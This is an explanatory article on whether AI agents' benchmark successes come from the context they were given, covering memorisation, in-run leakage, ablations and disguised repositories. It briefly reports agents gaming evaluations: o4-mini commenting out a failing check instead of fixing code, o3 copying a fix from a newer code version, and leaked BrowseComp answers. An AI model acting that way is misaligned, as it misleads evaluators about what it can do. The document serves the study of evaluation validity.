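# Checking that an AI agent's benchmark success comes from the information it was given

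## What does it mean for an agent to succeed because of what it was given?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out using tools such as a search engine, a file editor or a command line, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. Evaluators call the prompts, tools and control code around the model its scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses evaluating "an agent" to mean evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can affect scores substantially. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% on one coding benchmark when it ran in a different scaffold.

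A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and, usually, an automatic grader. The supplied context for a task is everything the agent is supposed to have, including the instructions, any files and documents, and the results of the tools it may use. Each attempt produces a trace, which is the full record of prompts, visible reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. A turn is one model output in the trace plus the tool result it leads to. The published score is usually only the share of tasks that the agent passed.

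An agent can get every answer right without working it out from the supplied context, though most readers of a score assume the answers came from there. The model may have seen an answer in training, or the agent may have come across it during the run in a place the task did not intend.

### A bug report and a television series

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 coding tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request, which averages 195 words, in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. The human programmers' fixes changed about 33 lines on average. The agent receives the report and the repository (the project's folder of code) as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the reference solution (the original human fix, also called the gold patch) or the tests that decide the result. Some of those tests fail on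 the old code and should pass after the fix, and the rest check that the change broke nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the originals for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

One of these tasks, django-11451, appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The bug report is about Django, a framework for building websites, whose login function queries the database even when it receives no username. The human fix adds two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. An agent that solves the task as intended searches the repository for the function, reads it, finds the query and edits the file.

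BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the question writers picked a person, place or thing, listed properties that together single it out, and asked for the thing. One question asks for the name of a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor from Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. The writers checked that another person could not answer within ten minutes. The agent starts with only the question and gets nearly all of its supplied context later, from the cast lists and biographies its searches return.

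### The intended route and its rivals

The agent is meant to find the answer by reading, searching and reasoning about the context it was given. It can also reach the same correct answer in three other ways.

**Memorised data** is task-specific material that the model reproduces from its training. Jimenez and colleagues thought such reproduction unlikely in 2023. They gave models the files that needed editing and compared tasks from before and after the start of that year. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models also showed little difference. Later evidence weakens that conclusion. In February 2026 OpenAI reported giving GPT-5.2 the identifier of django-11451 and a fragment of the bug report, with no code. The model named the right file and function and wrote out the two lines that the fix adds. It placed them above the statement that looks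 for a missing username among the function's other arguments, when they belong below it. An agent with the repository open could easily have corrected the placement, and its pass would then have depended on both memory and the information it was given.

**In-run leakage** occurs when the agent finds the answer during the run, in a place the task's designers did not intend. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its own traces for this and found that OpenAI's o3 had solved 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks after looking up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Leakage can happen even when the task was not in the model's training data, so it can spoil a benchmark written after the model's release.

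**Prompt artefacts** are features of the prompt's wording, examples or format that raise or lower success without being part of the task. They can overlap with memorisation, as in an example from OpenAI's audit. Given only the identifier django-11099 and asked for the task's exact text, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the gold patch word for word. A test set-up that includes the identifier in the prompt may therefore give the model a cue that no working programmer's bug report would contain, even though the identifier doesn't describe the bug.

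All three routes violate what *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls task validity, the condition that an agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Weak grading is a different fault that lets a wrong or incomplete answer pass. For example, CAISI caught o4-mini commenting out a failing check instead of fixing the code.

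The fixes that people often suggest when they report bugs are a borderline case. Some researchers count them as leaked solutions. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports contain them and many projects ask for them. Their view seems right about the source of the answer, since an agent that copies a fix from the report has used what it was given. However, passing this way is poor evidence that the agent can diagnose a bug.

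Passing the tests doesn't show how an agent arrived at its fix. Four agents could pass with the same two lines for django-11451, even if one worked them out by reading the function, one wrote them from memory, one copied them from a newer version of Django, and one recalled them because it saw the identifier. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that any successful bug fix may reflect understanding or a patch the agent copied from the project's version history.

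### The context gain

"Because of what it was given" is a causal phrase, and the natural way to make it exact is a comparison. Would the same agent have passed if the context had been absent, or different? Agents do not behave identically from run to run, so the answer has to be a difference between probabilities:

G = P(pass with context) − P(pass without it)

G is the context gain. Evaluators estimate it by running the same task many times in each condition and subtracting the pass rates.

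Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, built 15 tasks for this comparison, including costing a list of parts and auditing airline bookings. The correct answers depend on house rules in a separate document of a few kilobytes. The team ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold five times per task with the document and five times without it, using byte-identical task instructions. The agent passed 51 of 75 runs with the document and none of 75 without it, so G was 0.68. On the parts-costing task, they also tried a document with plausible but wrong rules, such as an overhead rate of 15% instead of 12%. The agent passed all five runs with the correct document and none of the five with the wrong one. On that task, at least, success depended on the document's content and not just its presence.

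Each condition was run only five times, so the results for any one task are uncertain. When a task has no passes in five runs, the 95% interval that Tian and colleagues report for its pass rate still extends to 43%. The figure pooled across tasks is much more precise.

G is smaller when the context is useful but not essential. On τ²-bench, a telecoms-support benchmark, adding a workflow manual raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 34.2% to 51.8%, a gain of 17.6 points. If only 34.2 attempts in 100 succeed without the manual, then at least 17.6 of the 51.8 successes with it, about a third, must have needed it. G should not be used alone, because it doesn't show what share of the successes depended on the context. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write contexts full of new material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and tested language models on applying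 it. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks with the context and less than 1% without it. The gain is only about 23 points, but nearly every success depended on the context.

G describes a particular agent, including its scaffold. Tian and colleagues found that a weaker model, Qwen3.6-Plus, running in a different scaffold, failed two of the tasks every time even with the document available. When they pasted the rules and the data into an ordinary conversation, the same model recited the rules and solved both tasks in all 20 attempts. They suspect it had trouble finding files, using tools or formatting its output in the scaffold. A low gain can therefore mean the agent never got as far as using the context.

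A high gain does not show how the context helped the agent succeed. Suppose an evaluator removes the repository from django-11451. Models can sometimes name the buggy file without seeing any code, but a patch has to fit the exact lines around it, so the pass rate will probably collapse. G will then be large even if the fix came from memory and the agent needed the repository only to see where to put it. G will also be large if the repository's version history contains the later fix, because removing the repository removes that leak too. G therefore measures how much success depends on the context, but showing that the agent used the context as intended requires separate evidence.

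### One run, a score, an ability

People draw three kinds of conclusion from agent benchmarks, and evidence that settles one of them may hardly touch the others.

A claim about one run is that the agent got its answer from the supplied context in that run. A revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard this is to establish, even with the trace. Anthropic flagged 11 BrowseComp answers that a multi-agent version of the model had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The agent could evidently answer those eight without the leak, but this does not show how it got the original answers, since an agent can read a leaked answer that it would have found anyway.

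A benchmark score is a proportion, and the same incident made little difference to it. Anthropic's correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, or by three questions in 1,266. CAISI's two cases of code lookup were also under half a percent of the tasks. Memorisation is more worrying for benchmark scores because it may affect many tasks at once, often without any suspicious tool call in the trace. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, partly because it had concluded that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

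The broadest claims are about a model's general ability, such as that it can debug software or do research. These claims need what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which isolated scores cannot support claims about an ability such as reasoning until researchers have a theory of how that ability relates to others and have tested models against that theory.

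According to Brand and Denain, nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django alone, and annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the benchmark's tasks within an hour. If evaluators could prove that every pass came from solving the task as intended, the score would be good evidence about small repairs to well-known Python projects but still rather weak evidence about software engineering at large.

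### What an expert may fairly bring

An agent should be able to use general knowledge that isn't in the supplied context. To fix Django, it has to know Python, just as a hired programmer would. The problem is when it already knows the particular answer, and much of what models retain from training falls somewhere between general knowledge and knowledge of that answer.

Another of OpenAI's examples falls in that middle ground. The hidden tests for django-14725 require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its visible reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that such a parameter had appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2 and decided to implement it. A Django specialist today might well remember the same thing from reading release notes, as professionals ordinarily do. But a specialist working on the task before the fix existed could not have known about the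 parameter, because the fix introduced it. A workable rule of thumb is to ask what an expert could have known while the report was still open.

The rule doesn't settle how to treat familiarity with the project. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models pieces of SWE-bench Verified descriptions without any code, and human judges looked in the responses for task-specific details that the prompt had not supplied. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% the details included parts of the actual patch or tests. The 18% figure is hard to explain except by exposure to the answer. The 65% figure is more ambiguous because it also counts naming the affected file or function. A long-standing Django maintainer who heard that the login function mishandles a missing username could name the file too.

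The same difficulty arises in web search. A model that has learned many actors' biographies may name the television series a question asks for without searching, even if it has never seen the question. Bean and colleagues note that commonsense tests also make it hard to separate reasoning from stored knowledge, and they recommend testing the background knowledge directly and adjusting the score for it.

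How much prior knowledge to allow depends on the claim. A company that wants an agent to maintain a Django site has no reason to discount the model's familiarity with Django, but a company with a private codebase that no model was trained on should heavily discount results that rely on such familiarity.

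## Can the agent still pass when the context is taken away?

To calculate the context gain, evaluators need the agent's pass rate without the context. They measure it with a context ablation, running the same task again with some or all of the supplied context removed. In a closed-book run, the agent gets only the question, with no documents, files or tools. A correct answer in a closed-book run must have come from the model's training, clues in the question or luck.

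### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first decides what to remove. On BrowseComp, removing the search tools also removes every page the agent might have read. On SWE-bench, the evaluator can remove the whole repository, remove the code but leave a list of file names, or remove only the functions that the human fix changed. These versions can give very different results, because a model that fails without the repository may do well when it sees the file names.

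Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the question, the answer format, the number of attempts and the grader. The instructions usually have to change a little, because an agent told to search and check its sources may decline to answer when it can do neither. Both conditions also need the same scoring measure. Some evaluators count a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds (pass@4), and others average the four (avg@4). For the same runs, pass@4 is never lower than avg@4 and is often much higher.

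The evaluator also needs to know how well blind guessing would score. With three equally common labels, it gets about a third right. If some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common one scores higher, and researchers call that score the majority baseline. Blind guessing almost never produces a working bug fix or the title of an obscure television series, so its score is close to zero on SWE-bench and BrowseComp.

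Finally, the agent should attempt the same tasks with and without the context, because two different sets of tasks might differ in difficulty. Even then, the two totals don't show which tasks the agent passed with the context but failed without it.

### Datasets that gave the answer away

The method is older than language-model agents. In 2018 several groups tried it on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, a large dataset, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote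 the hypotheses had left clues. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody" or by mentioning a cat, probably because many of the photographs behind the premises showed dogs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that hypothesis-only models significantly beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets.

Researchers call such a model a partial-input baseline. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, built them for tests that pair a question with a passage. They replaced the passage or the question with a random one instead of deleting it, so that the models could run unchanged. The results varied widely. When the task was to fill in a missing verb from a children's book, one model scored 55.7% without the right passage and 52.5% with it. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text from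 the passage, a model's word-overlap score fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the right passage. Kaushik and Lipton also found that models sometimes scored about as well with only the last sentence of a twenty-sentence story as with the whole story. They asked researchers to publish full and partial-input scores side by side, and suspected that papers introducing datasets got through peer review more easily if they left out the partial-input scores.

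*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) reports an early ablation of an agent task. The agent had to walk through a simulated house and answer a question, such as what colour the car is. A program that never saw the house, and gave the most common answer to the most similar training question, got 48.45% right. The best navigating agent scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object and 44.32% when it started 50 steps away. The majority baseline was only 17.15%, so it badly understated how well a program could do without seeing the house. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also occurred in the training set. Better test construction can prevent this kind of guessing from succeeding. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) includes a similar test, IQUAD V1, which its designers had randomised. On that test, a model with only the images or only the question stayed within two points of the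 41.7% baseline, while the full model reached 88.3%.

For these older baselines, researchers trained a new model from scratch on the reduced inputs, so its score measured the clues in the dataset. In a closed-book agent run, evaluators test a finished model without retraining it, so the score measures how well that model can answer from its earlier training. A later model may score higher on the same questions.

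A low score without the context is harder to interpret than a high one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a rigged version of SNLI. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that neither word revealed the label but the pair always did. Any partial-input baseline would do no better than chance, yet a model with the full input could get everything right without understanding a sentence. They found a milder case in the real data, where adding the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model from 70.1% to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard. An agent's failure without the repository is just as hard to interpret, since the repository may have contained a leaked fix.

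### Bug reports without the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a bug report and the project's name. Each model had to name one file that needed editing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the reference solution. They compared SWE-bench Verified with five other sets of tasks, and the two strongest models scored as follows.

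| Tasks | Number | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 73% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 71% |
| Mostly newer tasks, same projects | 217 | 59% | 56% |
| Seven popular projects outside SWE-bench | 245 | 55% | 56% |
| RefactorBench (restructuring Python code) | 39 | 43% | 51% |
| C# projects | 75 | 30% | 36% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on projects outside SWE-bench, slightly lower than the figure in its chart. With either figure, the gap is more than 15 points. Liang and colleagues attribute it to memorisation, partly of individual tasks and partly of the twelve projects in SWE-bench.

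The gap between Verified and outside projects isn't explained by reports that name the file. A correct path appears in 27% of the Verified reports and 26% of the reports from outside projects. When the team dropped every report with a file path or an import statement, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% outside.

Good guessing is harder to rule out. One of the Verified reports describes a problem with `RidgeClassifierCV` in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and includes code that calls it from `linear_model`. Anyone who knows how scikit-learn arranges its folders has a good idea where to look. The filter should catch that report because of its import line, but it would keep a report that mentioned only the class name. It may also be harder to guess where to look in the outside projects, which include the enormous PyTorch. The paper's comparison of repository sizes leaves those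 projects out.

The rows for the same projects are more informative, because the model's general familiarity with the project changes much less. For o3, the 7-point gap between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks could just about be sampling error. The 17-point gap between Verified and the newer tasks is too large for that, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 25 points. Part of this larger gap may be because human reviewers had removed vague reports from Verified. But o3 also scored 10 points higher on the other SWE-bench tasks, which nobody had filtered this way, than on the newer ones. Two plausible reasons are that models were exposed to the older tasks in training and that they know an older layout of each project better than the current one.

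Liang and colleagues also tried removing less of the context. They gave the model the right file without the functions that the fix changed, and measured what share of the five-token sequences it wrote also appeared in the human version (a token is a word or a piece of one). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on tasks from other projects. Guessable file names can't explain this difference, since the model was given the file. Some of the overlap may still come from memory of the project's old code, because a fix often changes only a few lines of a function that had been public for years.

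In December 2025 Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, reported an even larger gap. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the files that a fix would touch. For comparison they took 500 reports from BeetleBox, a bug-finding dataset, choosing 100 from each of five Python projects and replacing any that the first author judged too vague. They also used 159 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new ones. In one condition the model saw only the report, and in the other it also saw a list of every file path in the repository. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

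| Tasks | Number | All files, report only | At least one file, report only | At least one file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

The team says the two models did almost 6 times better on Verified than on BeetleBox with the report alone, and about 3 times better than on SWE-rebench. The actual ratios across the two models are 5.3 for BeetleBox and 3.3 to 7.9 for SWE-rebench.

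Those ratios use the strictest measure, which requires finding every file, and much of the advantage on Verified seems to come from that choice. Among tasks where Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file, it found all of them in about 90% on Verified but fewer than 30% on BeetleBox. That gap would be expected if most Verified fixes touch a single file and BeetleBox fixes often touch several, and the comparison does not adjust for the number of files. When one correct file is enough, the advantage shrinks to between 1.6 and 2.4 times. Prathifkumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find a single file by chance, from a mention in the report, or from a telling file name, but they consider the all-files result hard to dismiss.

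The last column of the table shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once it had the list of file paths, did slightly better on the January 2025 tasks than on Verified. So much of its advantage on Verified without the list may have come from knowing the file names in these projects. That is still memory, but it is closer to a maintainer's familiarity with the project than to knowledge of the fix.

An evaluator can also restore the context gradually. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, human experts split each Verified report into pieces, from broad to specific, which the researchers revealed to the model one round at a time. They sorted what the model recalled into four levels: nothing valid, the affected file or symbol, the logic of the repair, and actual patch or test content. The model saw the task's identifier from the first round, and this may have prompted some of the recall.

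### Search questions without search

BrowseComp's questions are supposed to be nearly impossible without the web. Anthropic tested this with Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model). The model scored 86.9% with search, code execution and maximum thinking, and 24.0% with no tools and no thinking.

Anthropic ran the second test because some BrowseComp answers had leaked online and had probably entered the training data. But not every correct answer came from a leak. In some transcripts, which ran past 5,000 tokens, the model worked through candidates using what it knew. Among transcripts of 5,000 tokens or fewer, 15.1% of the answers were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper bound on memorisation of the benchmark. It's an upper bound because a short correct answer can also come from general knowledge.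 However, it covers only what the model can recall from the question alone, and the questions with short transcripts may not be a representative sample. The difference between 86.9% and 24.0% also can't be attributed to search alone, since Anthropic switched off thinking at the same time.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a broader set of closed-book runs, covering six models and four benchmarks. Pass@4 without tools ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score at 44.5% and gained 28.5 points with tools, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% and gained 49.4 points. The closed-book scores are only roughly comparable between models, because DeepSeek answered with thinking switched off and the GLM and Kimi models reasoned first. They also aren't comparable with the paper's main results, which use avg@4. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 scores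 60.4% on BrowseComp by avg@4 and 73.0% by pass@4.

The team then tried a less drastic ablation on BrowseComp-Plus, which draws on BrowseComp's questions and comes with a fixed library of documents, labelled by whether they support the answer. The agents kept their search tool, but the team removed every supporting document. Average pass@4 was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models closed-book, with no search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

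The paper's explanation is that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess, so they abandon good guesses when they don't find confirmation. Its evidence comes from traces of ordinary runs, where more than half of the search queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When an agent did retrieve supporting evidence, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But competent human researchers also form hypotheses before searching, and the instructions probably matter too. The closed-book prompt included an instruction to commit to the best guess, while the default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that follows the search prompt should tend to withhold answers it can't support.

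To prevent models from answering from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and the team excluded widely reported events. Reviewers removed any question that could be answered from older pages or that one of three people solved within 30 minutes. Every model scored under 2% when tested closed-book.

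With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the individual drops range from 13.8 to 35.8, with nine of the eleven models losing at least 25. The ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp, almost 17 points behind GLM 5.1 there, but came sixth on the new questions, ahead of GLM 5.1.

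To check whether the new questions were just harder, the team gave both sets to people who had not written any of them and who had to spend at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for humans, but weaker evidence about agents, which all depended on a single search service that may cover recent, obscure pages less well. If memory explained the whole fall, the models that knew most closed-book should also have lost most, and that pattern is weak. Kimi-K2.5 answered 19.7% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book and lost 30.1 points on the new benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many closed-book, 44.5%, but lost only slightly more, 32.4 points. Memory very likely accounts for part of the fall, but these results don't show how much.

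### What 42 passes can show

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once with the context and once without it. It passes 70 with the context and 30 without it, including 28 that it passes both times. So it passes 42 tasks only with the context and 2 only without it, and it fails the other 28 both times.

| | Passes without context | Fails without context |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with context** | 28 | 42 |
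| **Fails with context** | 2 | 28 |

The context gain is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which is also (42 − 2)/100. The totals alone would have given the same 0.40, but the number of tasks passed both with and without the context could then have been anything from 0 to 30. If it had been 0, all 70 successes would have needed the context, and the context would have caused the agent to fail 30 tasks it could otherwise do.

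Running the same tasks with and without the context also makes the estimate of the gain more precise. The standard error of the gain is √(42 + 2 − (42 − 2)²/100)/100, or about 0.053, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 50 points. Two separate samples of 100 tasks with the same pass rates would give an interval of about 27 to 53 points.

Some of the 42 tasks that the agent passed only with the context are there by luck. If the agent passes a task half the time with or without the context, there is a one-in-four chance that it will pass only with the context, and the same chance that it will pass only without it. Tasks on which the context makes no difference should therefore fall into these two groups equally often. The agent passed 2 tasks only without the context, so a reasonable guess is that about 2 of the 42 are also due to luck. Repeating each task several times would show which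 ones.

That leaves about 40 tasks where the agent needed something in the context, or 57% of its 70 successes. Neither the table nor the gain shows how the context helped.

The agent might, for instance, have remembered the fix once it saw the code. A closed-book run misses this kind of memory, because the question alone may not trigger it. Liang and colleagues tested for it by showing models only the lines just before each changed block of code, with no bug report, and asking them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block word for word in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. These figures probably overstate memorisation. A changed block can be a single obvious line, and the team did not run this test on unfamiliar code for comparison. Still, it is risky to assume that memory played no part in any of the 40 tasks. As with the code words that Feng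 and colleagues planted, the agent may recall the fix only when it sees the report and the code together.

The agent passed 28 tasks both with and without the context. It could pass these tasks without the context, but it may still have used the context when it had it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether natural language inference models ignore the context in examples that can be solved without it. They picked examples that a simpler model had solved from the hypothesis alone or from surface word patterns, then rewrote the context by hand so that the correct answer changed. A model relying on the hypothesis would have kept giving the old answer, but the full model got about three-quarters of the 600 rewritten examples right. Its accuracy was only 42% on examples where the answer changed from "neutral"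 to "implied".

Their model was a small classifier, not an agent, but the same reasoning applies to agents. An agent that partly remembers a Django fix may still read the function before editing it. The *LiveBrowseComp* agents evidently relied on retrieved evidence even for questions they could answer from memory, since they failed most of those questions without it. The table therefore doesn't show whether the agent used memory, the context or both on the 28 tasks. An evaluator can learn more by changing the context so that the remembered answer is wrong, for instance by altering the repository, and seeing which answer the agent gives.

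## Does the agent still pass when the context is altered?

Removing the repository leaves the agent with much less information than it would have in the real task. If the evaluator alters the repository instead, the agent still has code to read and a bug to fix. But an agent that relies on memory may not recognise the altered code, or may write a remembered fix that no longer works.

In django-11451, the fix makes the login function return early if the username or password is missing. An evaluator could make an answer-preserving change by renaming the function and everything around it without changing what the code does. The same two-line fix would still be right under the new names. In a counterfactual edit, the evaluator might rewrite the bug report and the hidden tests so that a missing username must raise an error. An agent that pasted in the remembered fix would then fail. The evaluator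 could also plant a value by asking for a log message that contains a code from the project's documentation, and generating that code at random just before the run so that it can't be in any training data.

| Change | If the agent passes | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving | It managed without the familiar details, but may still have recognised the task | It relied on familiar details, or the change made the task harder |
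| Counterfactual | It used the altered information, unless it guessed | The old answer points to memory; any other wrong answer leaves the cause open |
| Planted value | It obtained the value during the run, from the intended place or from a leak | It missed the value, or found it and went wrong elsewhere |

Agents also fail unaltered tasks, so evaluators compare pass rates on the original and altered versions of many tasks.

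### Django under other names

Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises the repositories in SWE-bench Verified at four levels without changing what the code does.

At Level 1, one language model rephrases the bug report and drops incidental details, and another checks that the new version keeps everything the task requires.

Level 2 renames the project's files, modules, classes and functions. The software collects every name that belongs to the project, leaving out Python's own vocabulary and the names of outside libraries, then splits each name into parts and swaps each part for a plausible alternative. For example, `QuerySet`, a class that Django uses for database queries, becomes `LedgerSuite`, with "Ledger" replacing "Query" and "Suite" replacing "Set". Other names containing "Query" can get "Ledger" too, so related names still look related. The files on disk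 keep their real names. A translator between the agent and the repository converts everything the agent reads into the new names, and converts the agent's commands back before they run. Because the renaming is reversible, the benchmark's own tests can grade the final patch.

Level 3 reorders the functions, classes and methods within a file but keeps each one after any code it needs when the file loads. Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug without changing what the code does. To save compute, the team applied these two levels only to files that the human fix changes.

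For the reordered and rewritten code, the team ran the project's tests on every altered version and kept a version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests that exposed the bug still failed. This confirmed that the bug remained and that the rest of the tested code worked. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level. The renaming had no comparable automatic check and relied on the reviewers and on rules built into the translator. This is a weakness because a mistranslated command could make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to memory.

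The agents ran in a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent, with at most 250 actions per task. These are their pass rates:

| Version of the task | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Level 1: report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Level 2: names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| Level 3: code reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
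| Level 4: code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

With all four changes in place, the models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Gemini had the largest loss, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure in the team's recall test. The largest loss on the full 500 tasks was 11.2 points.

Renaming mattered most. It alone accounted for 7.4 of the 8.4 points that GPT 5.1 lost in total, and for DeepSeek's entire loss. Only GPT-5.4-mini lost much more from the four changes together than from renaming alone. Rewording the bug report made no difference to two models and little to the third. Reordering and rewriting the code also had small effects, but those changes reached only a few files, so comparing them with renaming isn't quite fair.

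Chen and colleagues describe their results as averages over three randomised versions of each task. The average number of passes over three runs of 500 tasks should be a whole number only about a third of the time. All fifteen of the first three models' pass rates on altered tasks correspond to whole numbers of passes, so the table may show single runs. According to the paper, the drops from renaming are statistically significant either way, but I would not rely on differences of a point or two.

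The disguise also made the agents take about twice as many actions per task, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. Exploration, which included moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small experiments, made up 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek. The rest were editing and testing. In django-11999, where Django overwrites a display method that the user has defined, the agent originally searched for the method's name under `django/db/models/` and found the right file at once. In the disguised repository, it listed directories, read tests and built a small reproduction of the bug before confirming the location. It submitted the same patch both times, after 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised version.

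An agent that passes in a disguised repository may still be relying on memory. The bug's behaviour and the logic of the fix are unchanged, so a model could recognise the problem from its description and write the remembered fix with the new names.

### Nineteen passes

Chen and colleagues tested whether disguising a repository makes it harder to work in. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model, and it scored 17.27% on both the original and disguised versions. They concluded that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve.

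That conclusion rests on 19 passes in each condition. The standard error of each pass rate is √(0.173 × 0.827/110), or about 3.6 points. On the older tasks, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, just under a quarter of its passes. The same relative loss on the new tasks would be only four or five passes, or about 4 points.

The control is too small to detect a loss of that size reliably. If only eight of the 110 tasks changed outcome, four in each direction, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 5. The result is evidence against a loss of 11 points on the new tasks, but a model that passes only 17% of them starts with a pass rate that has much less room to fall.

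The action counts are more persuasive. The disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on the old tasks and by only 8% on the new ones. Before the disguise, the agent needed fewer actions on the old tasks than on the new ones (11 against 16), and afterwards it needed slightly more (20 against 17). This is consistent with the agent having already known the older projects and being unable to use that knowledge after the disguise. That knowledge could still be of Django in general rather than of the particular fix.

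### What a clear name is worth

Names also help an agent that remembers nothing. A programmer who had never seen Django could guess that `QuerySet` relates to database queries, but might think `LedgerSuite` was accounting code. Some replacements keep more of the meaning. In django-11999, for example, the folders `db/models/fields` became `storage_engine/object_models/entries`. But when a new name is vaguer or more misleading than the old one, the agent has lost some of the context it was given, so a lower pass rate is not evidence of memorisation.

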